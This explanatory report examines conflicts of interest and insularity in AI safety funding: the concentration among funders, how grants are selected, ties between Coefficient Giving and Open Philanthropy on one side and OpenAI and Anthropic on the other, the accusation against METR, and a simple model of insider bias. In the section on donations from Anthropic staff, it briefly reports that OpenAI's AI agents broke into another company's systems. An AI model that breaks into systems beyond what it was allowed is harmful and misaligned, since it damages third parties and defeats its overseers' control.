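# Conflicts of interest and insularity in the targeted funding of AI safety research

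## How is AI safety research selected for funding, and what counts as a conflict of interest?

AI safety research is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Some of it is technical, such as studying what happens inside a model, testing models for dangerous abilities, or finding training methods that make them reliably do what their developers intend. The rest concerns governance, meaning the laws, company practices and international agreements that might keep powerful systems under control. AI companies, universities and government institutes employ many of the researchers. Small non-profit organisations, funded largely by grants from philanthropists, do much of the remaining work.

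A handful of funders make most of those grants. They use *targeted selection*, which means choosing grantees by evaluators' judgement of their expected value, including seeking out people who have not applied. An *evaluator* is anyone who assesses grants for a funder, whether a staff grantmaker, fund manager, part-time recommender or reviewer.

Because the field is small, evaluators often know the people whose work they assess, and often agree with them about what matters. These ties give evaluators information that a stranger would lack. They also raise the worry that evaluators will fund their friends, and the separate worry that a close circle will keep funding its own ideas.

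### The funders

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety work in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in the field and draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient reported committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and said it was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

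Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, lists thirteen funders, including Manifund, with best guesses of how much each will give to AI safety in 2026.

| Funder | Expected giving, 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | No, but runs open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | No |
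| Macroscopic | $100 million | No |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | No |
| BlueDot Impact | $11 million | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | $10 million | Yes |
| Manifund | $8 million | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million | Yes |

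The figures total about $1.85 billion, of which Coefficient accounts for roughly 54%. The total counts some dollars twice, since one funder on the list may give money to another to pass on. Counting donors instead of organisations makes the field look even more concentrated. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he backs Lightcone Commons. Both funders use versions of the *S-process*, in which each evaluator states how much they value funding each project and an algorithm divides the money.

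The last column matters most for applicants without connections. The six funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million, under 8% of the total. That figure understates the funding such applicants can seek, because Coefficient Giving also runs open calls for particular kinds of work, including *Project Tailwind*, which is for people who might found AI safety organisations. But Coefficient's *Grantmaking Process* states that its team typically identifies most of its grantees directly.

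Open competition is more common among smaller grants. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new initiative under Manifund, ran a $1 million round with money from a single donor, Anton Makiievskyi. It drew 581 applications. Screening removed 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects received an average of about $30,000.

### From first contact to payment

A Coefficient grant for AI safety research usually begins when an evaluator notices a researcher. According to 80,000 Hours, evaluators usually find candidates through conferences, recent papers, and their own ideas for projects that someone should run. Personal ties can influence selection at this stage, before any document exists, because people the evaluator already knows are easier to think of and contact.

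If the first conversation goes well, the evaluator writes a short note for senior colleagues, who decide whether the idea deserves a full evaluation. Renewals often skip this step if the new grant is not much larger than the old one. So do "discretionary" grants, which certain senior staff can recommend from a small pool of money without the standard approval process.

The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Evaluators in AI safety do fewer calculations at this stage than evaluators in other areas of philanthropy. According to 80,000 Hours, they mostly combine personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with peers and the results of similar grants, and they ask people who have worked with the applicant about her. Because the field is small, these referees may be friends of the evaluator or rivals of the applicant.

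The evaluator also helps to shape the proposal. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) drew on two and a half years at Coefficient to describe suggesting a different budget, a longer grant period, an extra hire or a more ambitious plan. He said that a big part of the job is arguing for good grants to approvers who lack the time to investigate. The managers who give conditional approval therefore rely on a write-up by someone who is advocating for the grant and helped to write the plan. If the evaluator likes the applicant for the wrong reasons, the managers will find little evidence of it in the file.

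Conditional approval often takes a week or two. A funding partner then carries out legal checks and formally approves the grant. This step rarely changes the outcome, as over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have ended in payment. Afterwards the evaluator checks in with the grantee, commonly every six months, and may investigate the renewal. By then the grant itself has created a tie, because the evaluator and grantee have worked together for a year or more and the evaluator has an earlier judgement to defend.

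Coefficient recently shortened this approval process, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the primary investigator. Applicants wait less, but fewer colleagues can notice a tie to an applicant.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications

The Long-Term Future Fund, which ran from 2017 until its managers closed it in August 2026, made small grants, many of them to individuals. It published its selection method in unusual detail. According to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), a lead investigator weighed each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other fund managers could then add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold had varied between 2.0 and 2.5 but was 2.9 in August 2023, when money was short. Between March 2022 and March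 2023, the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million.

One score can decide whether a grant is funded. Suppose the lead gives 4 and two colleagues give 2 and 2.5. The average is 2.83, which clears a threshold of 2.5 but not one of 2.9. If the lead likes the applicant and gives 4.5 instead, the average rises to 3.0, which clears both. With *n* scorers, an extra point from one of them raises the average by 1/*n*, so the lead has more influence when fewer colleagues score. The scores also may not be independent. At the related ARM Fund, the other managers read the lead's written assessment before they score (*Our grantmaking process*).

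Personal ties probably matter most for applicants near the funding threshold. Linch Zhang, one of the fund's managers, described the typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university with a mentor in the field and a proposal that the managers did not find compelling. Such applicants had often attended groups or conferences in effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good with limited resources, which provided much of AI safety's early funding. Further signs of dedication would help them, and rumours of bad conduct would hurt them. Managers learn of both through a social network, so an equally able applicant from outside it might avoid harmful rumours but would have few ways to show dedication that the managers would recognise.

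### Answering applications and seeking out founders

Evaluators call assessing incoming proposals and renewals "passive" grantmaking. "Active" grantmaking starts from a gap in the field. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance team, described the steps as scoping a project that would fill the gap, headhunting a suitable founder, and persuading that person to take the money. He judged that this had worked very well in the past but took much more staff time.

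Active grantmaking relies more on personal networks than reviewing proposals does, because there are no applications to bring strangers to the evaluator's attention. The evaluator has to think of people who could fill a gap, and then be confident enough in one of them to suggest that they leave their job. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, describes finding candidates as searching one's network, and points out that this assumes the evaluator happens to know someone suitable. Active grantmaking is also harder to review afterward. A funder can count the applicants it rejected and compare them with the ones it chose, but it has no record of the people its evaluators never thought of.

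Wider searches can offset this. Muehlhauser has written that much of Coefficient's success with new founders came from people outside its staff's immediate networks, and the company has sought recruiters to help with the search. Project Tailwind lets strangers put themselves forward. But his team also closed an open request for proposals on AI governance so that staff could do more headhunting. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that they hoped its successor would preserve a well-known place where people could apply at any time without an introduction.

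### The shortage of evaluators

Coefficient says it makes such trade-offs because it lacks staff. Hazell estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, though he had low confidence in the figure and spent 20 minutes on it. Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post from May, estimates that a new evaluator at Coefficient would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The amount of money available may also grow. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away shares worth $112 billion at the listing price, for causes of all kinds.

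Many of the replies to Muehlhauser were sceptical. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has served as a part-time evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, said he could name five organisations able to put an extra $10 million to good use. That fund hires people for a month or two and grants millions based on common sense. Alexander argued that Coefficient could copy this quick method if it works, and that the fund should stop if it does not. Muehlhauser answered that some organisations want money from other sources, others are waiting for review, and some extra spending falls below Coefficient's bar. He added that most of the new staff time would go into strategy and headhunting, which take far longer than responding to applications.

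Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, estimated that there are roughly 1,400 people working in AI safety and perhaps 50 full-time evaluators, or 28 people per evaluator, which does not sound like an overload. A Coefficient evaluator replied that the relevant number is how many people could join the field if somebody paid them. Aaron Scher, another commenter, identified the main issue better than either of them. He said the case for more evaluators depends on whether active grantmaking works, and that he had seen no evidence strong enough to settle that. His doubt seems fair, because the funder itself reported the best-known successes.

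Coefficient has plenty of applicants but too few who meet its hiring standard, and part of that standard is already being close to the field. One rejected candidate posted the letter Coefficient sent out after the same hiring round. In it, Coefficient wrote that it had received over 1,500 applications and that the candidates who stood out had meaningful prior exposure to AI safety, biosecurity or a neighbouring field. Muehlhauser had cited four colleagues as proof that Coefficient hires people with little experience, but a commenter replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

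Funders also disagreed about whether evaluators' limited time was the largest obstacle to spending billions well. The outgoing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund who wrote its closing announcement did not think it was. In his view, full-time evaluators rarely develop deep knowledge of any area, so the fund had relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded. Such evaluators bring expertise, but they are judging their own colleagues and competitors.

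### Conflicts of interest and insularity

A *conflict of interest* is a private interest or relationship that could sway an evaluator's official decision, or that others could reasonably suspect of swaying it. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* uses a similar definition, covers close friends and mentors as well as money, and distinguishes actual, potential and perceived conflicts. Suppose an evaluator's husband runs a research group. The conflict is potential until the group applies and she is assigned its application, at which point it becomes actual. A perceived conflict can exist without a current interest. Even if the couple divorced years ago and she has no feelings for or against him, a rival applicant who remembers the marriage could reasonably doubt her decision.

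An evaluator can have a conflict of interest without committing misconduct or judging badly. The usual responses are *disclosure* (telling colleagues, donors or the public about the conflict) and *recusal* (withdrawing the evaluator fully or partly from the decision).

A conflict of interest can remain even after the financial interest is removed. The Long-Term Future Fund sent much of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a platform that one of the fund's managers had started, and Lightcone waived its 5% in fees to avoid a perceived conflict. A reader welcomed the waiver but said the bigger issue was bias in where the money went, since many recipients would surely be friends and former colleagues of the people allocating it.

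*Insularity* is a group's reliance on its own members for evaluators, advice, applicants and standards of good work. It can exist even when nobody has a conflict of interest. For example, an evaluator who has never met an applicant and has no stake in the outcome might reject an unusual proposal because everyone she consults thinks the approach is hopeless. They may be right, but their agreement is weak evidence if they all learned the subject from the same few people. *Shared priors* are beliefs that evaluators hold in common before they read an application, such as which risks matter and which research could help. Recusal doesn't remove the influence of these beliefs, because the colleague who takes over the application holds them too.

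### Fairness, legitimacy and idea diversity

People may object to insider funding out of concern for fairness, legitimacy or idea diversity. *Fairness* means that applicants of equal merit have equal chances, whomever they know. *Legitimacy* means that applicants, donors and the public have good reason to accept the decisions, including those they dislike. *Idea diversity* is the range of distinct research approaches and assumptions among funded projects, and is separate from the demographic diversity of grantees.

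One of Coefficient Giving's recent grants shows how the three can differ. In 2026 it approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, establish an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. The grant could well widen the range of ideas, since it brings in people trained outside the field. It is hard to call the grant fair, because a less famous mathematician with an equally good plan had no comparable chance at the money. As for legitimacy, Coefficient announced the sum and how quickly it had approved the grant, but Manifund found the grant still missing from Coefficient's public database on November 1.

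The choice of remedy depends on which of these goals a funder cares about and how it finds its grantees. A *partial lottery* chooses at random among applications that have passed a quality check. It can even out applicants' chances, but it doesn't help people who were never invited to apply. *Blinding* hides applicants' identities from evaluators for all or part of the assessment, which is impossible when the evaluator picked the founder before the project existed. An *outside reviewer* has no social, professional or financial tie to the funder or the applicant. Few experts will fully meet that standard in a field where one organisation supplies over half the money.

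## What personal and financial ties connect funders, advisors and applicants?

When Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy, its evaluators had to disclose relationships with family, romantic partners, close friends, financial supporters, former employers, and mentors or mentees that overlapped with grants they might handle. They had to update these disclosures at least once a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Partner With Us*. There are public examples of most of these ties, and a few people appear in several of them.

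### Kinds of tie

The best-known family tie links Coefficient to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, her brother Dario is its chief executive, and Karnofsky now works there too, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient is also Transformer's primary funder.)

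Friendships are less often on public record. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quoted this disclosure and praised METR's candour. METR is funded by donations, so it asks philanthropists for money while assessing companies where its employees have friends.

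Past employment connects METR to a funder as well. Ajeya Cotra wrote reports at Open Philanthropy on when powerful AI might arrive and how it could take over, and she is now on METR's technical staff. If METR applied to Coefficient, her former colleagues could help assess the application.

Advisors can have ties that applicants never learn about. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's operator invited nine outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose likely effects were in dispute. Manifund lists the four whose names are public: the Center for AI Safety, CHAI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The panel has no vote, and the operator has said its earlier messages were wrong to say the panel could approve or veto grants. Still, applicants cannot tell whether any of the five unnamed organisations is a competitor.

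The OpenAI Foundation, the second-largest funder, has the most direct financial tie because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. If research it funded led regulators to restrict OpenAI's products, that stake could lose value. An OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the foundation's AI resilience team. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. By November 1 it had not published a list of them, so outsiders could not check whether any went to OpenAI's critics.

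### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's largest early grant for AI safety involved ties of family, shared housing and advisory roles. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a young nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. The money was for general support, so OpenAI did not have to spend it on safety research. In return, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance, and he planned to visit about once a week.

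Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also discloses that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, and much less from what the money paid for. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art, and employed leading researchers. Such a partner could make safety research more respectable and help Open Philanthropy understand the field better. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on reducing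 risk. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. It usually hesitated to supply too much of one organisation's budget, but OpenAI had other sources of money.

It also counted some of the ties as advantages, because OpenAI's leaders seemed to share its values and existing informal relationships between the two staffs would help them communicate. This is reasonable, since a director whom the staff trust will probably hear about problems sooner.

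But the ties may also have affected the evidence for the grant. Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind as the organisations that best fitted its description, and said it relied largely on its technical advisors for this view. At least two of those advisors worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy did not say whether they had commented on their own employer.

Open Philanthropy also made the grant without a competition. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this much broader partnership in response. Open Philanthropy's staff then visited OpenAI's office, talked to its leaders, and consulted other AI companies and safety organisations. OpenAI's staff reviewed the public explanation of the grant before it appeared.

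Cari Tuna told Forbes India that she and Dustin Moskovitz backed OpenAI and Anthropic before it was obvious that such companies would make money. Neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI, so they did not profit from its later success. Critics of the grant have pointed to the family tie. Some add that OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Amodei siblings left OpenAI to help found, later fueled a race to build more powerful language models. One critic asked whether a stricter stance on conflicts of interest would have changed these decisions, but left open whether the results would have been better or worse.

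Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, but that does not show whether the grant was wise. The money was meant to buy influence over safety, and OpenAI could have become just as important without Karnofsky on its board. Open Philanthropy planned to ask in later reviews whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did and whether OpenAI was a positive force. Its list of questions did not include whether the relationships had swayed the original decision. A funder with no friends at OpenAI might well have found the stated reasons persuasive, but nobody can now tell whether it would have offered as much.

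Outsiders can at least debate the case, because Open Philanthropy published the relationships. Five months later, it stopped publishing such relationships by default, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*.

### Staff who move from funders to AI companies

Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy full-time in early 2019 and later led the team that investigated the beliefs behind its priorities. The team studied when powerful AI might arrive, how fast it might improve, how much it would change the world and how dangerous it could be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he had left at the end of October and would start at Anthropic in mid-November, where he would help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. He had shown the announcement to communications staff at both organisations but said he spoke only for himself.

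Carlsmith mainly did research at Open Philanthropy, so his case differs from that of an evaluator who approves a grant and then joins the grantee. His move matters more for the flow of ideas, because he helped a funder decide what to believe about AI and now helps a company decide how its AI should behave. Karnofsky's move to Anthropic brought the two organisations closer still. He led the development of the February 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it intends to manage the risks of its models.

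A move like this can create a conflict of interest before it happens. An evaluator who hopes to work at an AI company has a reason to avoid funding its harshest critics. Open Philanthropy's disclosure list explicitly included former employers but not possible future ones, which evaluators would have had to report under the catch-all for other interests. After the move, the evaluator's former colleagues have a friend at the company, which may help them understand it better or lead them to give it too much benefit of the doubt. Nothing public suggests that Carlsmith's plans affected any grant.

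### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He and Tuna moved the shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and Forbes India valued them at about $500 million that November. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

The shares may now be worth much more. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a later Forbes estimate that the holding was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, which would make the shares worth up to $7.7 billion. Anthropic then listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, and the Associated Press reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, the shares would be worth up to $12 billion if the foundation has sold none and new share issues have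 not diluted its stake.

Outsiders have had trouble checking these figures. Forbes did not name the nonprofit vehicle, though Moskovitz later said the shares were entirely in "our foundation". The couple's foundation is Good Ventures, which provides most of Coefficient's money. Its latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets and lists hundreds of public stocks by name, but groups private investments into broad categories and does not mention Anthropic. Now that Anthropic is a public company, a future filing may show the holding.

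Because of the transfer, Moskovitz and Tuna can't enrich themselves with gains on the shares. But if Anthropic does well, their foundation still has more to give away, including to people who study Anthropic or lobby for laws that would affect it. This is still a reason for suspicion, though an unusual one because nobody keeps the money. A funder may care a great deal about the size of its budget, and its evaluators' plans and jobs may depend on that budget.

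### Donations from Anthropic's staff

Much larger sums may come from people who work at Anthropic. The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and those pledges were worth $112 billion at the listing. Transformer estimated the same pledges at $37.8 billion in early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Anthropic has also pledged 5% of its shares, which would be worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation.

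Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, a projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) warns that the price of AI companies' shares increasingly determines how much money is available for independent scrutiny of those companies. Her example is Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient. OpenAI brought it in as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

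Personal ties could also steer the donations. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, over twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Karnofsky has acknowledged that many Anthropic employees are part of the AI safety community socially and could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. A nonprofit that disputed those claims would be criticising its donors' employer, and perhaps reducing the value of the shares they were about to give away.

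Critics suspect funders of protecting AI companies. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation is difficult to test because a funder with no shares in any AI company might also turn down PauseAI US if it thought the campaign would fail or do harm.

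### The charge against METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators, who assess models and safety practices, the same kind of access as employees. He named METR as a possible evaluator. Days later, Substack writer Kevin Bass accused METR of depending on Anthropic's wealth. His post on X drew nearly 5 million views, and Protos reported the accusation without checking whether it was true.

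Bass (2026) argued that METR cannot risk harming Anthropic. He reasoned that Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares and pays for the organisations that fund METR, so those organisations would lose their money if Anthropic collapsed. He added that the foundation also pays for journalism about the dangers of AI, which increases demand for METR's work. He concluded that METR was on Anthropic's payroll and asked Congress to investigate.

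Some of these claims can be checked. Others are guesses about motives.

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares | Moskovitz confirmed this |
| The shares are worth more than $7.7 billion | This is about the most they could be worth at May's valuation, if Forbes's upper limit is right |
| They make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio | Unconfirmed, and doubtful at May's valuation |
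| Moskovitz's money supports AI journalism | Coefficient gave $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center, which says donors do not control its reporting |
| Moskovitz's money supports METR | METR names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient as a donor, but its list is incomplete |
| Anthropic pays METR | METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models |
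| METR cannot afford to harm Anthropic | An inference about motives, which METR's public criticism of Anthropic weakens |

Bass's claim about the portfolio fails a rough calculation. If the $10.1 billion in the tax filing excluded the Anthropic shares entirely, adding $7.7 billion for them would bring the total to $17.8 billion, and the shares would make up 43% of it. At the listing valuation they could make up 54%, so the claim may have become true since he made it. Both percentages assume that the foundation's other assets kept their value.

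METR thanks its funders in a funding statement that names the Audacious Project, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations including Pew, Packard, Schmidt Sciences and Astralis, the AI Security Institute, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. The list ends with "many others". METR has also received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz supplied nearly half the money in that fund's main 2026 round, so some of his wealth could have reached METR indirectly, but METR does not say when it received those grants or who paid for them.

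Bass's case also depends on how much, if any, of METR's new funding came from Moskovitz's foundation. METR announced $71 million in new commitments over about six months. It could easily do without $1 million of that, but a $40 million contribution from the foundation would make Bass's case much stronger. METR has not published a breakdown by donor.

METR's standing policies address part of the charge. METR says that it has never received payment for assessments that identify a company, that it tries to have broad and independent funding, and that its reports disclose any conflicts it cannot remove. METR's *Why donate?* adds that it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written that it was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed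 below half of its funding. The stricter rule blocks the donations that Karnofsky described, but not a gift from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares.

Moskovitz replied that he got no personal benefit from the shares, and Berger wrote that the shares had not gone to Coefficient. Both replies address who owns the shares but not Bass's main argument, that organisations funded from Anthropic wealth have a reason to want more of it. One commenter made this point to Berger and mentioned Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei.

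METR has criticised Anthropic in public, which counts against Bass's conclusion. In a May 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said that a survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". A finding that could delay a major product or cut the company's share price would be a harder test.

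Gyges made a better argument against METR's independence, because he started from ties that METR had disclosed. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would usually be considered unfit to audit it. Gyges thought the same standard would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. He also objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it grants, and new donors would not solve either problem.

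A month after the charge, METR's team began work with employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that assessors should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it needs the company's permission to see the evidence.

### Attempts to cut the financial ties

On October 22, 2026, Coefficient announced that it and Good Ventures will by default donate all shares from their own investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. They expect to invest in several such companies over the coming years. Coefficient said that donating the shares would keep its AI policy funding independent of any financial interest in the companies that the policy affects. Manifund notes that the charity puts Coefficient's planned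 investments in the hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, but nobody knows yet what the shares will be worth.

The rule goes further than the 2025 transfer of Moskovitz's shares, because it gives the gains to an organisation with no role in AI. But the charity already depends heavily on the same funder, which weakens the rule. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant ever, which included $212 million of its own for the Against Malaria Foundation's nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If Coefficient had planned to give the charity another $200 million and the donated shares were worth $50 million, it could cut its own grant to $150 million and spend the difference elsewhere. It would then still benefit from a rise in the share price. Nothing suggests that Coefficient plans to do this, and it could remove the doubt by promising that the shares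 will come on top of its normal giving.

It is also unclear whether the rule covers the Anthropic shares, by far the largest known stake connected to Coefficient. Moskovitz bought them himself, years before the rule existed. Donating them to a malaria charity would answer much of Bass's complaint, but could deprive Good Ventures of as much as $12 billion that it might spend on its own priorities.

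The Astralis Foundation refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees, as well as from governments and from political parties active in AI policy. It pools money from well over a dozen donors and says that none of them dominates. These policies protect its grantees from some of the pressure that donors with a stake in AI can apply, but Astralis gives up the fastest-growing source of money for AI safety. The ban on employees also does not cover investors and former staff, who may own just as many shares.

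### How many grants go to people the evaluator already knows?

No AI safety funder appears to have published this figure. The cases above show that close ties exist, some of them at the top of the largest organisations, but they can't show how common such ties are among ordinary grants. People notice and discuss a $30 million grant to the employer of the executive director's housemates, but they rarely hear about a $50,000 grant, whether it goes to an evaluator's old classmate or to a stranger.

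The best evidence in the other direction is Luke Muehlhauser's remark about successful founders from outside the staff's "immediate networks", but he gave no numbers. Those founders could also include friends of friends, who can reach an evaluator much more easily than strangers can.

Coefficient could produce a rough count of ties between its evaluators and grantees without much work. Its main AI fund lists 189 grants for 2025. If its evaluators still keep lists of their relationships, it could compare those lists with the grants and publish the total without naming anyone. The count would miss weaker ties, such as having met at a conference, unless evaluators also noted how they first heard of each applicant.

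Even a good count of grants to acquaintances is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose 100 people could do a piece of research equally well and the evaluator knows 40 of them. If 40% of her grants go to people she knows, the ties have made no difference to applicants' chances. If 80% do, an acquaintance is six times as likely as a stranger to get a grant. She might be favouring her friends, or she might never have heard of the other 60. To tell which, a funder would need to know whom she had considered and turned down.

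## Do evaluators judge people they know better or worse?

An evaluator who knows an applicant may have information about him, such as whether he finishes what he starts, but she may also want him funded for reasons unrelated to the quality of his work. Both may influence her decision without her knowing how much each contributed. Economists have tried to separate these effects in medical research, academic promotion and venture capital. There appears to be no comparable study of AI safety grants.

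### The hits-based case for accepting ties

Open Philanthropy defended its ties in *Hits-based Giving* (2016), an essay by Holden Karnofsky. He started from expected value, which weights each possible result by its probability, so that a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He reasoned that if a few enormous successes account for most of the good a funder does, it should be willing to back projects that are more than 90% likely to fail. His examples of such "hits" include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, widely credited with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill.

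A funder looking for hits can't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, because an idea with both probably has other funders already. It has to rely on people who know a field deeply, and those people tend to have friends in it. Karnofsky used himself as an example. He lived with people who shared his interest in effective altruism and spent much of his time with those whose thinking he most respected. If he had asked his friends not to advise Open Philanthropy or seek its money, he would have lost some of the opinions he valued most and might have missed the next hit, which could be worth more than many sound grants put together. The following year, Open Philanthropy recommended its $30 million grant to OpenAI, where two of his housemates worked.

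Karnofsky accepted that ties bring a "greatly elevated risk" of losing objectivity, and he said staff should take five precautions: tell decision-makers about relevant ties, look for the best counterarguments, learn the most important issues themselves, ask how their relationships might be distorting their view, and get input from colleagues without such ties. In late 2025, a Coefficient Giving newsletter by Klemin still listed hits-based giving among the concepts essential to the organisation's grantmaking.

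The essay makes a good case against banning friends' proposals outright, but a funder could also let friends apply and have someone else decide. The same reasoning supports looking harder among strangers. Suppose 1,050 people might each produce a hit, all with the same small probability, and an evaluator knows 50 of them. Over 95% of the hits will come from people she doesn't know. For her friends to produce half of the hits, they would each have to be 20 times as likely to succeed as the others. They may well be better than average, since she chose them partly for their ability, but Karnofsky gave no evidence of how much better. His argument also depends on her recognising a good project more reliably when she knows the person behind it.

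That is plausible for the kind of grantmaking he described. Open Philanthropy has called betting on people, rather than on particular projects, ideal for hits-based giving. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, an evaluator wrote that when funders turn down a project within their scope, the reason is usually the applicant or the applicant's fit with the project, and that most grantmakers don't spend much time on any given grant. If an evaluator has only a few hours, already knowing the applicant helps a lot. But Open Philanthropy has acknowledged that it is often very difficult to judge people reliably, especially if they lack a track record. A friend's impression matters most for those applicants, and it is also hardest to check for them.

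### When an insider's estimate is better

A simple model shows how much favouritism is worth accepting in return for better information. Suppose each project has a true value that nobody can observe when the applicant asks for money. An insider who knows the applicant estimates this value with a bias *b* in the applicant's favour, and with random errors whose standard deviation (roughly, their typical size) is *s1*. A stranger has no bias, but his random errors have a larger standard deviation, *s2*.

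Statisticians often measure accuracy by mean squared error, the average of the squared gap between the estimate and the truth. Since the random errors average out to zero, the two estimates have these mean squared errors:

- Insider: *b*² + *s1*²
- Stranger: *s2*²

The insider is therefore more accurate when *b*² is less than *s2*² − *s1*². If *s2* is 10 and *s1* is 6, the difference is 100 − 36 = 64, so she is more accurate if her bias is under 8. With a bias of 5, her mean squared error is 25 + 36 = 61, against 100 for the stranger. With a bias of 9, her mean squared error is 81 + 36 = 117, and the funder would do better to ask the stranger.

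The answer depends heavily on how much information the tie provides. If knowing the applicant reduces the insider's noise only to 9, her bias has to stay under about 4.4. A funder would need all three quantities to use the formula, and measuring them requires the true values of many past projects, which no AI safety funder has.

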